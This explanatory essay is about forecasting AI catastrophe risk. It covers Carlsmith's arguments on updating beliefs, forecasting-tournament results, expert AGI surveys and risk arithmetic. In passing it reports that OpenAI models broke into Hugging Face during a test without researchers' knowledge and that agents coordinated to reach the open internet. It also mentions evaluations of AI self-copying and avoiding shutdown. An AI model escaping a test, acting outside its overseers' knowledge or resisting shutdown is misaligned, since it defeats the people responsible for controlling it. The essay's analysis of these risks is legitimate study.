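The argument's weak point is its assumption that one's later reaction will be sound. Carlsmith mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane and have no reason to adopt that estimate in advance. He generally trusts his future self more, since his future self will have seen more, and compares the case to soldiers who knew in the abstract that the trenches would be terrible but hadn't taken it in.

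Research on the truth effect suggests a way to decide whether a person's future belief should count today. It should if they would move to 50% because a new system did something more probable in a dangerous world than in a safe one, but not if they would move only because the idea had become familiar and easy to picture.

Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule mechanically. Someone forced to give a probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and then, a moment later, one in 10^40. They never had a precise belief, so the change doesn't mean they received ten-billion-to-one evidence. Someone who sees that their old estimate was badly wrong should just say "oops" and change it, without worrying about consistency.

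The summer of 2026 was a test of this kind. In September a Bloomberg article, republished in Greek by Insider.gr, reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, and that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. It said that pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but that their fears had now entered public consciousness. Someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, and thought such an incident twice as likely if AI was on a dangerous path than if it was not, should have moved to about 4%. To move to 20%, they would have had to think the incident about 12 times as likely (own arithmetic, with invented figures). If they moved further than the evidence supported, either they were overreacting or their original 2% was too low.

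### How low estimates have fared

The institute's earlier and larger study, a 2022 tournament, is a partial check on forecasters who started low. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They differed most over AI. The superforecasters' estimates were 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction from AI, figures given in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others.

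The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but takes the wide spread of published estimates as a sign that "we are clueless".

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Across the results of three tests of AI systems and a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. On the logarithmic score, those two forecasts receive penalties of 5.4 and 3.5 bits, whereas "I don't know", scored as 50%, would have received a penalty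 of 1 bit (own arithmetic).

Overall, though, a simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The forecasters had also been too optimistic about green technology. Expecting little change would have worked badly for AI but well for carbon capture. In 2024 machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

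The experts were still too cautious about AI three years later. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of problems. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier systems had solved three between them, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

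*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports a survey from that spring. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two figures gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (own arithmetic).

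The panel had also raised its estimate of AI's likely importance. On a ten-point scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at 9, superforecasters' average expectation for 2040 had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May one system had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a forecaster who thinks another rise is likely needn't raise their estimate now, because an unlikely large fall can balance a likely small rise. They should raise it now if the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later is higher than today's estimate.

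Scott Alexander expects AGI sooner than the panel does. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge work and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He still leaves 25% for dates after 2045, partly in deference to the "Nothing Ever Happens heuristic".

### Capabilities and catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities haven't thereby underestimated its dangers. The sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability to very powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160 (own arithmetic). No test of ability could settle that disagreement, because both sides already expect AI to pass. The risk of catastrophe is the product of two probabilities:

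P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI is built and a 1% chance that it kills everyone if it is, for a total risk of 0.3%. If rapid progress persuades them that powerful AI is 90% likely, the risk triples to 0.9% (own arithmetic). To reach 20%, they would have to raise the second probability, which depends on what goals AI systems will have, how well people can control them and how hard it is to kill everyone.

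Success on the resolved questions doesn't show who is right about long-term risk either, since people's accuracy on short-range questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of that risk. The panel in 2026 expected AI to matter more, but 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. Someone can expect a good outcome on balance and still worry about a small chance of disaster, so these answers don't measure the risk.

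Public arguments often mix the question of how capable AI will become with the question of whether it could cause a catastrophe. In October 2026, Alexander wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker, a psychologist, had apparently found further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. If that is fair, Pinker has a poor record of forecasting AI capabilities. But Pinker had also argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that a later model will surpass people. That answers the first half of Pinker's argument but not the second. An AI more intelligent than any person could still need years of slow experiments before it could do anything catastrophic, and the history of GPT models doesn't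 show whether it would.

The two groups in the 2023 study looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would move them, and the concerned group would worry less if none appeared. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

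Nobody can wait to see whether a forecast of extinction comes true, but people could count smaller disasters and extrapolate. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

The extrapolation depends heavily on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or nearly six tenfold steps up from a thousand. If each step halves the frequency, the largest disasters are about 60 times rarer than the smallest. If each step cuts it to a fifth, they are about 13,000 times rarer (own arithmetic, with invented rates). Researchers would need to observe AI disasters of several sizes to estimate the rate. A run of quiet years could also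 mislead them, because in some of the scenarios that worry the concerned group, things look fine until shortly before they go very wrong.
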